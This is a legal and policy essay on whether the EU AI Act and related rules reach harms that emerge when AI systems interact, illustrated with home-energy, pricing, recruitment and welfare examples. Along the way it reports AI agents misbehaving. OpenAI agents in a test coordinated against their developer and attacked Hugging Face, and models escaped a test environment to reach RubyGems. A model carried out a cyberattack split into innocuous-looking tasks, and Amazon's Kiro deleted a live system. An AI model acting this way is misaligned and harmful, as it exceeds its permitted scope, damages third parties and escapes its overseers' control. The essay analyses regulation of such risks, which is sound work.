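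Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe a similar division of work in a 2025 cyberattack, which Anthropic reported that November. A state-linked group broke its plan into tasks that each looked innocuous, and Anthropic's model Claude carried them out without the full context. This confirms that attackers split up harmful work. But this group used one company's model and directed it themselves, so the case is better evidence of misuse than of interactive risk.

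In other experiments, the agents make their own decisions. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a supply of clean water. The models' interactions depleted these resources faster, until the whole system collapsed. No attacker was involved, and the harm came from the total amount the agents took, so interaction was clearly the cause.

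The people who design these simulations decide how much overuse the resource can withstand. In the five-fleet fishing example, a designer who let the fish reproduce a little faster would see no collapse. The simulations are useful for comparing agents under the same conditions, or for checking whether a rule or a chance to negotiate helps. But they are a poor guide to how often real agents would exhaust a real resource. In practice, owners can also set quotas, charge a fee or switch an agent off.

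### Recent incidents with AI agents

The largest recorded case of unplanned coordination between AI agents took place in July 2026, during an evaluation of OpenAI agents' hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI agents, published an account that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

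Wright (2026), in *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation*, writes that roughly 1,200 agents hacked the platform, but by METR's figures some 500 of them took no part in the attack. Wright also quotes the technology commentator Carmi Levy, who calls what is happening now "fairly benign" and says that nobody's systems are really being broken into. That claim is hard to reconcile with the attack described in the same article.

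The case shows that recent agents can coordinate on a large scale against their developer's wishes. It is weaker evidence for the problem that critics of the AI Act have in mind. One company ran all the agents, which makes this the legally easier case, and the models were not low-risk products, since OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. It is also unclear from the number of messages whether a single agent could have broken in alone.

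In another example, from Fernández Ashman and colleagues, a Russian network called Pravda spread pro-Kremlin stories, and several companies' AI models began to repeat them as legitimate information. The researchers present this as multi-agent interaction, but their description does not support that, because each model would have repeated the stories even if the others had never existed. The harm to public debate may still be serious, and it would become interactive if the models started to learn from or cite one another's answers.

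### How much the sceptics can explain away

A sceptic can accept every number above and still doubt that the risk from interacting AI systems is serious, because much of the evidence concerns older software, comes from a laboratory or involves only one operator. Different objections apply to different cases.

| Case | Involves modern AI? | Happened outside a laboratory? | Had independent operators? | Did the harm need interaction? |
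|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| German petrol stations, from 2017 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, though perhaps with a common supplier | Very probably |
| Jones and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, but older models | No | No | Yes, in the pair with the largest gain |
| Shared-resource simulations | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Yes | Yes, although it began in a test | No | Unclear |

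No case meets every criterion. The petrol station case comes closest, but nobody outside the companies knows what kind of software set the prices.

Whether cases involving older software are good evidence about modern AI depends on the claim. Simple rules are enough to produce feedback, as the two booksellers' programs showed, and replacing those programs with language models would not remove it. Darius and colleagues define software agents broadly enough to include a program that controls the heating. Under that definition, the Flash Crash is direct evidence about agents. But a modern agent can also read the news, explain its plans and negotiate, while a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume cannot. A modern agent might notice that the market has run out of buyers and stop selling. It might also find ways to coordinate that older programs lacked, as the OpenAI agents did.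 The older cases cannot show which of these effects is larger.

The objection to laboratory evidence is stronger when the evidence is used to estimate how likely a disaster is. An experiment can prove that a danger exists with one convincing example, as Jones and colleagues did for tests on single models. Estimating how often harm will occur requires knowing how often real systems meet under the same conditions. Scenarios are even less informative about frequency. Darius and colleagues built theirs from recent developments in research, and they write that the study of systemic risks from interacting AI is only beginning. Their scenarios can suggest where to look for harm but are not cases of it.

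The objection that one company ran all the agents matters mostly for the law. The risk to Hugging Face was just as real as it would have been with fifty companies. But to show that it becomes unclear who is responsible when several companies are involved, critics need cases with independent operators, and the two good ones both come from markets where programs set prices or trade.

Lessons from financial markets may not apply elsewhere. Darius and colleagues stress that systemic risks depend on the field in which they arise, and they expect that the pattern of interactions behind a financial collapse will probably not occur in any other field. In a share market, thousands of programs can react to a price within a second, and nobody has to deliver anything physical. Power grid equipment can respond only so fast, and welfare agencies may take weeks to make a decision. The Flash Crash therefore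 gives some reason to examine the electricity market, where programs also trade on prices, but much less reason to expect sudden collapse in a welfare system.

Recorded cases are also an unrepresentative sample. The press reports crashes but not the days when programs steadied a market by buying while others sold, so a list of incidents makes interaction look more dangerous than it is. Slow harm biases the record in the other direction because it is easy to miss. A German driver who paid an extra €1.40 had no way to tell that two programs had caused it. Researchers needed price histories from many stations to find the effect, and even they had to infer which stations used the software. In markets where nobody collects such data, a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that there is no harm.

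## The case that the AI Act leaves interactive risks out

Slow or scattered harm usually goes unnoticed unless someone has a duty to look for it. Critics of the AI Act argue that, for most interacting systems, nobody has that duty. Nugteren is particularly concerned about narrow agents in apps, online services and company software, which are subject to few obligations but will routinely interact with other agents. Together they may create risks that no single provider has to assess. Readers can check the critics' claim against each provision in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026.

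### Classification by intended purpose

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to check before sale. The second is that its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, the annex lists particular uses and defines nearly all of them by what the system is intended to do.

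The provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A company therefore cannot advertise software as protection against blackouts and deny that purpose in its instructions. The definition includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies, but it does not mention what other companies' systems will be doing at the same time.

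In the home-energy example, each of the four firms serves 50,000 homes and adds 150 MW of demand to a network with 500 MW to spare. Suppose the water heaters and car chargers have their own safety cut-outs, so a faulty agent cannot scald anyone or start a fire.

The agents are unlikely to be classed as high-risk for being part of a regulated product. According to the explanatory part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system does not have a safety function just because it operates inside such a product. Under the Omnibus, outside checks that a product needs only for reasons such as radio interference also do not count towards high-risk status, which could matter for chargers with a wireless connection.

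That leaves the Annex III entry on critical infrastructure, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other things. A household agent arguably uses the electricity supply but doesn't help run it. Even if it did, the entry would cover it only if it were intended as a safety component.

Under the new Article 6(1b), an agent that only lowers bills and has no safety function is still a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. A home-energy firm would therefore have to consider what happens if its agents fail. At worst, a fault would switch on the appliances in all 50,000 homes at once and add 150 MW, which the network can easily carry. The firm would conclude that its agents are not a safety component, but its assessment would miss the blackout, which happens while every agent is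 working correctly.

If one firm served all 200,000 homes, the same fault would add 600 MW and black out the region. The case for classifying its agents as safety components would be much stronger, even though the software and the total load would be the same. The risk class can therefore depend on how many firms share a market. This is a more serious problem for the Act than a provider misclassifying its product, because here each provider applies the test correctly.

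A defender of the Act could reply that a firm should take its competitors' demand into account. If the other three firms are already drawing 450 MW, a fault that adds 150 MW does cause a blackout. The wording does not rule out this reading, but a firm would need its competitors' figures to apply it, and Article 6 does not entitle the firm to those figures.

If their agents are not classed as high-risk, the firms have no duty under the Act to manage risks, test the agents, monitor them after sale or report incidents. They also don't have to explain why they consider the agents low-risk. A provider that considers its system low-risk must document its reasons and register the system only if it claims an exemption for a use listed in Annex III. The authorities that enforce the Act may therefore not know that four firms' agents share a network.

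Other examples of interactive risk give mixed results:

| System | In Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home-energy agents | Probably not | Their purpose is to lower bills, and one firm's fault would not overload the network |
| Petrol-pricing software | No | No entry covers retail prices |
| Share-trading programs | No | The entries on finance cover credit scoring and life and health insurance |
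| Agents that balance a power network | Probably, if their stated purpose is to prevent outages | They would be safety components in the supply of electricity |
| Agents that assess welfare claims | Yes | The list includes decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits |

The two best-documented market cases, the Flash Crash and the German petrol stations, involve uses that are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Some of the software may fall outside the Act entirely, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume follows a fixed rule, so it probably does not qualify.

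Splitting up a task could be another way to avoid the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment. A company might divide a hiring decision among five agents and claim the exemption for each. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would prevent this by treating the five agents as one system, but Nugteren points out that they do so only where the agents jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Agents that are under separate control and merely affect one another have no such shared purpose.

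The Commission can also add uses to Annex III without a new law, but Article 7 restricts this power to the eight existing areas. Share trading does not clearly belong to any of them. Nugteren suggests that the Commission consider classifying highly autonomous agents as high-risk whatever their field. Doing so seems to go beyond the Commission's power under Article 7, so it would probably need new legislation.

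### What providers of high-risk systems have to look for

Being on the list does not solve the whole problem. Suppose the four firms' agents are meant to keep the network's load on target, and each firm states that purpose in its documentation. Article 9 would require each firm to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its system, reduce them and test the system before sale. A system that corrects 60% of each deviation would pass when tested alone, because the swings grow only once the fourth firm joins.

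The fourth firm's arrival would not oblige the other three to repeat their assessments. Only a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, and Article 3(23) defines that as a change to the AI system itself. A new competitor changes the conditions in which the older systems work without changing the systems themselves.

The Act does require providers to manage risks throughout a system's lifecycle and to evaluate other risks that emerge from their monitoring data. Each firm might therefore notice that the load has begun to swing, but it could not see that the combined strength of the four corrections is the cause. Nugteren notes that the Act requires providers to analyse interactions after sale but contains no mechanism for sharing the findings.

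Article 9(3) further limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. This does not necessarily exclude interactive risk, because one firm could prevent the harm through its own design. If three firms each correct 60% of the deviation and the fourth corrects only 10%, the combined correction is 190%, just below the 200% at which the swings stop dying out. But the fourth firm could not arrive at 10% without knowing the other firms' figures, and Article 9 does not require competitors to disclose them.

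The duty also covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Even if Annex III listed pricing software, its provider would probably not have to check whether petrol prices rose when a competitor used similar software. Article 9 clearly covers the type of harm in the case of the welfare agents, but each provider examines only its own system, while the error passes between agencies.

### Why the rules on systemic risk do not close the gap

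The rules for general-purpose AI models look more promising, because their central term is "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines it by three conditions:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
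- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model through the products built on it to their users.

A regional blackout could easily meet the second condition, but the first is an obstacle. If the four home-energy firms use small forecasting programs, no general-purpose model is involved and the rules don't apply. If all four build on the same leading model, its provider does have to assess systemic risks, and the model's reach across 200,000 homes counts towards the second condition. But switching on a water heater when electricity is cheap is not specific to advanced AI, since a timer connected to a price feed could do it.

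However, the definition can cover harm from agents that coordinate an attack, as the OpenAI agents did against Hugging Face in July 2026. Hacking at that level is plausibly specific to the most capable models. The definition still misses harm that arises when models combine ordinary abilities. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the stronger model refused harmful requests and the weaker one complied. The attack depended on both models, but the weaker model's provider would probably have no systemic-risk duties.

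The code of practice that accompanies these rules names collusion and miscoordination between models. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that it gives no guidance on how to reduce risks that emerge only between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for them. Nugteren adds that testing one model for a tendency to collude cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only when models interact.

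### Incident reports with one system in mind

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. This duty would not apply to the home-energy blackout, because none of the four firms' agents would be high-risk.

For systems that are high-risk, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

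- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This wording is broader than the critics suggest. It covers incidents that are not malfunctions, and an indirect contribution is enough. But the definition refers to a single AI system, and the requirement that a disruption be "irreversible" is hard to meet. If the power returns after six hours, the disruption may not qualify, and the blackout would then count only because of other effects, such as the death of a patient who depended on a ventilator at home.

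The claim that Article 73 assumes one system and one event is mainly about the Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission opened the draft to comments in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, companies had until 7 November to respond, and a final version was to apply from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

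Fernández Ashman and colleagues, who took part in the consultation, want the guidelines to state that unexpected behaviour can come from a system's interaction with others. They also object to the focus on single occurrences. The cyberattack that Anthropic reported involved harmless-looking tasks, none of which would clearly have been a reportable incident. The same problem arises when the steps of an attack are spread across several companies' agents.

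They describe the guidelines as legally binding, which is doubtful. Commission guidelines normally explain how the Commission reads a law, and they cannot narrow its text. Even if the draft leaves out indirect contributions, Article 3(49) still includes them. Better guidelines could therefore fix part of the problem for high-risk systems, but they could not extend the duty to other systems.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. These outsiders may see effects that no provider can see in its own records. The Act does have a complaints procedure, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, can act on complaints about the systems it oversees. But the Office's powers are for enforcing the Act, and in the home-energy case no firm has broken the Act.

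Even when two providers report, their reports may go to different places. Since the July amendments, the AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Suppose two AI hiring agents from different companies interact and unlawfully shut out a group of applicants. One company uses its own model and reports to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the authority in the company's home country. The other company uses someone else's model and reports to a national authority.

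Nugteren points out that each report contains only what its provider can observe in its own logs. Authorities can propose joint investigations if a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two countries, but somebody first has to realise that the two reports are about the same event. The AI Office's new role excludes systems in critical infrastructure, which remain with national authorities, so two power-network agents in one country would at least have the same type of supervisor.

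### Why lawmakers built the Act around single systems

Assessing one system at a time makes sense for a law meant to support the EU's internal market. Kommerskollegium notes that the EU adopted the Act under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to align national laws so that this market works. One aim was to stop each country from writing its own AI rules. A company that meets the common requirements can sell its product throughout the EU, as with lifts and toys under product-safety law. Those requirements have to concern things the company can check before sale.

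The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to issue a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility" before selling the system. If another company supplies a model, tool or component for the system, Article 25 usually requires that company to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it will give. This works along a supply chain, where the companies have contracts. Two charging companies whose programs affect each other only through the electricity price have no contract to which they could add such an agreement.

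Legal certainty is another reason. Under the current system, a provider can classify its product from the product's own design and documents. If the classification depended on which other systems were in use nearby, it could change whenever a competitor entered or left the market. A small company might sell an ordinary scheduling tool in May and find in June that the tool needed the full set of high-risk checks, even though the company hadn't changed it.

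The checks could become very expensive. Fifty products that might interact form 1,225 possible pairs and more than a quadrillion combinations of any size. Nugteren accepts that providers cannot test against every potential partner and wants them to examine selected situations, such as conflicting instructions or competitive pressure. The European Parliament and Council already cite a heavier compliance burden than expected as one reason for the 2026 amendments, and they stress that most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized.

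These reasons explain the Act's structure, but they do not establish that lawmakers wanted to leave interactive risks out. The explanatory text for the 2026 amendments shows part of their intention. According to that text, the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. It lists performance optimisation, efficiency and convenience among the functions that do not count. Lawmakers therefore deliberately excluded software that only saves its users money, such as individual home-energy agents. However, their reasoning is about the risk of each system and does not mention what many of them might do together, so the exclusion of their combined effect looks unintentional.

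The reason for the gap in the 2024 Act is harder to establish. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that lawmakers could not have considered the risks of highly capable autonomous agents, because such agents appeared only after the Act was drafted. This may explain why some of its rules fit agents badly. For example, the Act requires a way to stop a system, but stopping an agent does not undo an order it has already placed.

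It is less convincing as an explanation for the neglect of interactive risk. The Flash Crash happened well before the Act, and the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems. Most of the incidents that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe also involve agents acting alone. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. An ordinary product rule could in principle address that failure.

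Kommerskollegium offers the more plausible explanation that regulators worked within a legal structure not designed for population-level effects, rather than simply overlooking them. It adds that harm to people's thinking and behaviour is difficult to define, prove and attribute. Another reason is that separate authorities supervise products and platforms, and none has overall responsibility for risks to society. None of these explanations depends on lawmakers having decided to tolerate interactive harm, and the wording alone cannot show whether they considered and rejected a broader duty.

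### The wider complaint about collective harm

Some critics think the omission of interactive risk is part of a larger problem, that EU law mainly addresses harm to identifiable people. Kommerskollegium, a Swedish agency, builds on legal scholarship such as Smuha's 2021 article *Beyond the individual*, which is about the harm AI can do to society. The agency divides the risks into three groups. Informational risks affect what people can find out, cognitive risks affect how they interpret it over time, and behavioural risks affect what they choose and do.

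Several parts of the AI Act address these effects only partially. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A recommendation that makes one person slightly more likely to buy on credit will not reach that threshold, even if millions of people receive similar recommendations every day. Labels identify AI-generated content but do not limit how widely it spreads.

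The Act's aims and duties are also mismatched. Article 1 includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the values the Act protects. However, Article 6(3) exempts a listed use if the system poses no significant risk to the health, safety or fundamental rights of natural persons. A general loss of trust in news or elections is hard to express in those terms.

The Act uses the phrase "collective interests" in its definition of a widespread infringement. Fernández Ashman and colleagues rely on the phrase when they argue that incident reporting should protect democratic institutions and public health. The phrase helps their argument about the Act's purpose, but the definition requires conduct contrary to EU law, so it would not cover harm from several companies that each obeyed that law. One of its two versions also requires the same operator to have acted in at least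 three countries.

Kommerskollegium compares the situation with the history of chemicals regulation. Early European laws dealt with particular substances and isolated hazards. They proved inadequate when people were repeatedly exposed to many chemicals at once, and the EU moved to a broader framework, REACH, that considers risks across a substance's uses and life cycle. The comparison is useful because a mixture can be harmful even if each substance is safe at its usual dose. It is less helpful for testing, because an AI agent may change its behaviour in response to a competitor, whereas a chemical keeps its properties when another company starts selling a different one.

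To support its claims about collective harm, Kommerskollegium cites a 2012 field experiment with 61 million people as proof that online systems can influence political participation. It acknowledges that researchers still disagree about the size and social effects of filter bubbles, in which people see mainly information that matches their existing views. An experiment on one platform can show influence on a large population, but it provides little evidence about what happens when several companies' systems react to one another.

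The critics also propose different remedies. Nugteren and Gardhouse and Oueslati focus on guidance and technical standards that would make the existing duties work for agents. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want broader incident reporting. Kommerskollegium proposes no new legislation. It asks the EU to recognise collective harm explicitly and to make better use of several existing laws, including the Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks.

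Recognising collective harm would not be enough to reveal interactive harm. Each home-energy firm could carefully assess how its own agents affect society and still find no danger.

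## The case that existing rules already reach these risks

In September 2026, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards for AI. The spokesperson was answering a question about an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for slower AI development so that safety research can catch up (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The exchange was about the most capable models and has little bearing on household programs that share a power network. If the statement were true of interacting systems, the EU would only need to apply its existing rules.

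The Commission's fuller answer also covered advanced models, whose providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the legal powers exist. He told Soares that the Office needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use them.

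Even for these models, lawyers disagree about how far the powers extend. Article 2(8), reproduced in the ETO collection of AI laws, excludes research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face began as a laboratory test but reached another company's computers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission seems to take a broad view. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission's position supports the defenders' reading of the law, but the reporting duty did not lead OpenAI to file the report.

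The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* offers a more relevant defence, arguing that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* agrees in principle, explaining that lawmakers defined AI by what it does so that they would not have to update the definition for each new design. However, the Commission calls its view preliminary, and a system can be covered by the definition and still have almost no duties, as is the case for a home-energy agent. The defence therefore depends on what particular provisions require.

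### Provisions that mention other systems

Four parts of the Act refer to interaction with other systems, but they matter only for providers of high-risk systems, whose duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition creates no duty by itself, but Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of such misuse. Suppose a welfare agency uses a high-risk agent that can open applicants' medical records, and an employee connects it to another company's email agent. If that connection was foreseeable, the first agent's provider should have considered it, even if the agent's instructions advise against it. The definition therefore helps when two products together gain a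 dangerous ability, but not when everyone uses their system as intended, as the home-energy customers do.

Article 9 also covers foreseeable risks from intended use, and this part of the defence may get stronger without any change in the law. Nugteren points out that as agents from different companies interact more often, providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable. But a provider may foresee that its agent will interact with others and still be unable to predict what they will do together.

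Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems" (European Commission, *Article 15*). This requirement fits the welfare example in which one agency's agent wrongly labels an applicant high-risk and other agencies' agents adopt the label. A resilient agent might check the original record before relying on the label.

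The critics' best reply is that Article 15(4) protects a system from the mistakes of others, but interacting systems often cause harm when none of them has made a mistake. If four agents each correct 60% of a power network's deviation from its target, each works properly, but together they overshoot, and the growing swings harm the network. A defender could call those swings an inconsistency in the environment, which each agent must be able to handle. That reading seems possible, but no court has tested it because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

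Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe, where applicable, how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. The provider keeps this documentation for the authorities. An official who read all four firms' documentation could add up the corrections, reach 240%, and see the danger before the power failed. However, the Act does not require any official to make that comparison. A provider might also describe only the systems its product connects to directly and leave out those that affect it through a price or the load on a network.

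The clearest duty is in Article 72(2), which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems (European Commission, *Article 72*, official text as amended in July 2026). The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory text, extends this analysis of interactions to other devices and software, so a provider should not ignore a program merely because it is too simple to count as AI.

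A provider can sometimes work out the combined effect of an interaction without its competitors' figures, although critics object that each provider sees only its own part. Article 72(2) also allows it to use data from other sources. Suppose a balancing firm measures a load 100 MW too high and removes 60 MW, and a minute later the load is 140 MW too low. The load has fallen by 240 MW, so 180 MW of the correction came from elsewhere. If nothing else has changed, the firm can conclude that the others are correcting 180% of the deviation and that its own correction must stay below 20% for the swings to shrink. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring, so the firm would have a legal reason to act on this result.

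This answer works well for systems that can measure their combined effect, but many cannot. On a real network, the weather and people's habits also change the load, which makes the calculation less certain. Monitoring can reveal the swings only after they have begun. The duty also does not cover sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities, so in Critch and Russell's story of an algorithm that both employers and police use, a provider could miss the half of the loop that runs through arrests.

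The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. Providers of systems with listed high-risk uses may therefore get the guidance only three months before their duties start. If the template covered indirect interaction, such as through prices, it would partly clarify what "where relevant" means.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

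The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to naming interactive risk. This voluntary code helps model providers comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Nugteren reports that the code lists collusion and miscoordination as model tendencies that providers should evaluate. It also includes interaction with other AI systems, tool use and access to critical infrastructure among the relevant capabilities. Its safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of AI agents.

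A model provider can sometimes see more than the companies that build on its model. If all four home-energy firms used the same model, its provider could run thousands of copies in a simulated network and give them the same price signal. The copies might all switch on together, which no single firm's test would reveal. The Code does not clearly require such a test, because the blackout does not depend on advanced capabilities. But a provider that already tests for miscoordination could add it with little extra work.

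The Code's limits follow from whom it covers. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain that the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They warn that this approach may miss smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure. They also object that the Act's definition of systemic risk differs from the one used in finance.

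The Code also has less legal force than a formal standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, notes that providers are presumed to comply with the Act only if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised. The Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Following the Code therefore does not give providers that legal protection.

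Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents, commitments that regulators can check. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should examine whether companies keep these commitments and should specify the safeguards that regulators could demand, such as limits on internet access. He considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act, but warns that a provider can say it has shut down the model involved and is now using a different one.

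### When linked modules count as one system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, would prevent companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. The Commission would treat several AI systems as one if they belong to a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same would apply to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Parts that are genuinely separable and do not materially influence individual cases would be excluded.

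The German appliedAI Institute uses the example of a recruitment platform to show what this would change. The platform's vendor supplies a tool that screens CVs, and another company's tool analyses video interviews. The employer has built an assistant that uses data from both to draft interview notes. A dashboard from another vendor summarises how candidates felt about the process. Judged separately, the first two tools are high-risk, the assistant has only transparency duties, and the dashboard is low-risk.

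Under the draft, the assistant would probably become part of the high-risk system if its notes influence who gets the job. The dashboard would probably stay outside because it describes candidates' overall experience and plays no part in individual decisions. The draft can therefore treat products from several companies as one system, which weakens the claim that EU law applies to each company's product alone. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons says the draft effectively stops companies from artificially segmenting their systems. It is less clear which company would be responsible for the combined system, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

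The approach works less well when nobody has combined the systems. Suppose a second employer uses a competing recruitment platform. The first platform wrongly rejects a capable applicant, who then spends six more months out of work. The second platform deducts one point for each month without a job, so the applicant scores 68 instead of 74 and falls below the pass mark of 70. Each provider must assess its own high-risk platform, but neither has to assess the two together.

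Two competing platforms linked only by a gap in someone's CV hardly meet the draft's requirement that the systems form part of a more complex AI system. A defender could argue that the outputs were joint because the first platform's rejection influenced the second employer's decision, but the draft requires both conditions. The platforms therefore fall into the gap in coverage that Nugteren sees for agents under separate control.

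Under the draft, if a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. This could bring many general-purpose agents under the full rules, even though the Act has no category for agents.

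The full rules would still not cover most narrow household products, including the home-energy agents. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that most smart-home appliances meant for comfort or efficiency would not be high-risk if their failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. Software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently would be high-risk, because its failure could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide.

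The guidelines do not appear to be final yet. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and in September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described the text as a draft. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year. Even then they will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

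### Powers to add uses and to act against compliant systems

Defenders can also point out that the Act can change. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a high-risk use if it falls within one of the eight listed areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must review the list every year. Nugteren notes that autonomy, potential harm and a lack of other remedies are relevant to the decision, and all three could count in favour of listing some agents.

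Critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas, so the Commission could try to add software that shifts households' electricity use. Each firm classifies only its own product, which adds at most 150 MW, but the Commission would be judging a type of product and could consider all 600 MW. This is probably the strongest argument that the present Act could reach the home-energy agents.

A water-heater program may not fall under critical infrastructure, especially since lawmakers have just excluded software that only improves efficiency or convenience from the definition of a safety function. Listing the use would also give every provider the full set of duties, so a new company with 500 homes, which adds only 1.5 MW, would need the same kinds of checks as a firm with 50,000. Each company would then assess its own agents, so the assessments would not automatically reflect the Commission's wider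 view.

According to the European Commission's *Article 82*, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or the public interest, the national authority must require the operator to correct it. The Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. Because the authority does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule, Article 82 suits harm that arises when several sound products interact.

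If the four balancing agents made a network's load swing, an authority could order each firm to reduce its correction from 60% to 40%. The total would fall from 240% to 160%, and the swings would die out. The authority would first need to find the cause and decide whether all four firms or only the newest should change their product. It could also argue that each agent presents a risk under its current operating conditions, although the article refers to the risk of a single system.

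The main limit is again that Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems. An authority could not use it against the home-energy agents that save customers money, even after a blackout. General product-safety law would still apply, but the authority would have to show that an ordinary water-heater program is unsafe because other companies sell similar ones.

### Competition law

Competition law applies whatever a system's risk class under the AI Act, to a simple pricing program as much as to an advanced agent. Authorities can also demand documents from several companies at once. These features make competition law a natural candidate for addressing the kind of harm that Assad and colleagues found at German petrol stations, but the difficulty is proving what the law requires.

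EU law bans agreements and "concerted practices", meaning looser forms of coordination, that restrict competition. But it allows each company to watch its competitors and adapt by itself. In the example of two charging stations that both end up at 40 cents instead of 30, the legal position depends on how they got there:

| How the prices came to match | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| The owners agree on 40 cents and have their programs apply it | Unlawful agreement |
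| Both owners know that their common supplier's software will align prices, and accept it | Possibly an unlawful concerted practice |
| Both use the same supplier but do not know that its software aligns prices | Hard to prove coordination between the owners |
| Each program learns separately that 40 cents pays best | Usually lawful |

In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system that many travel agencies used. The system's operator sent the agencies a message about a cap on discounts and built the cap into the software. The Court held that if an agency knew of the message and did not distance itself from the cap, a national court could presume that it had taken part in a concerted practice. Companies therefore cannot avoid responsibility just because a program set their prices. But the message was important evidence, and there is no such message when two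 programs learn from prices alone.

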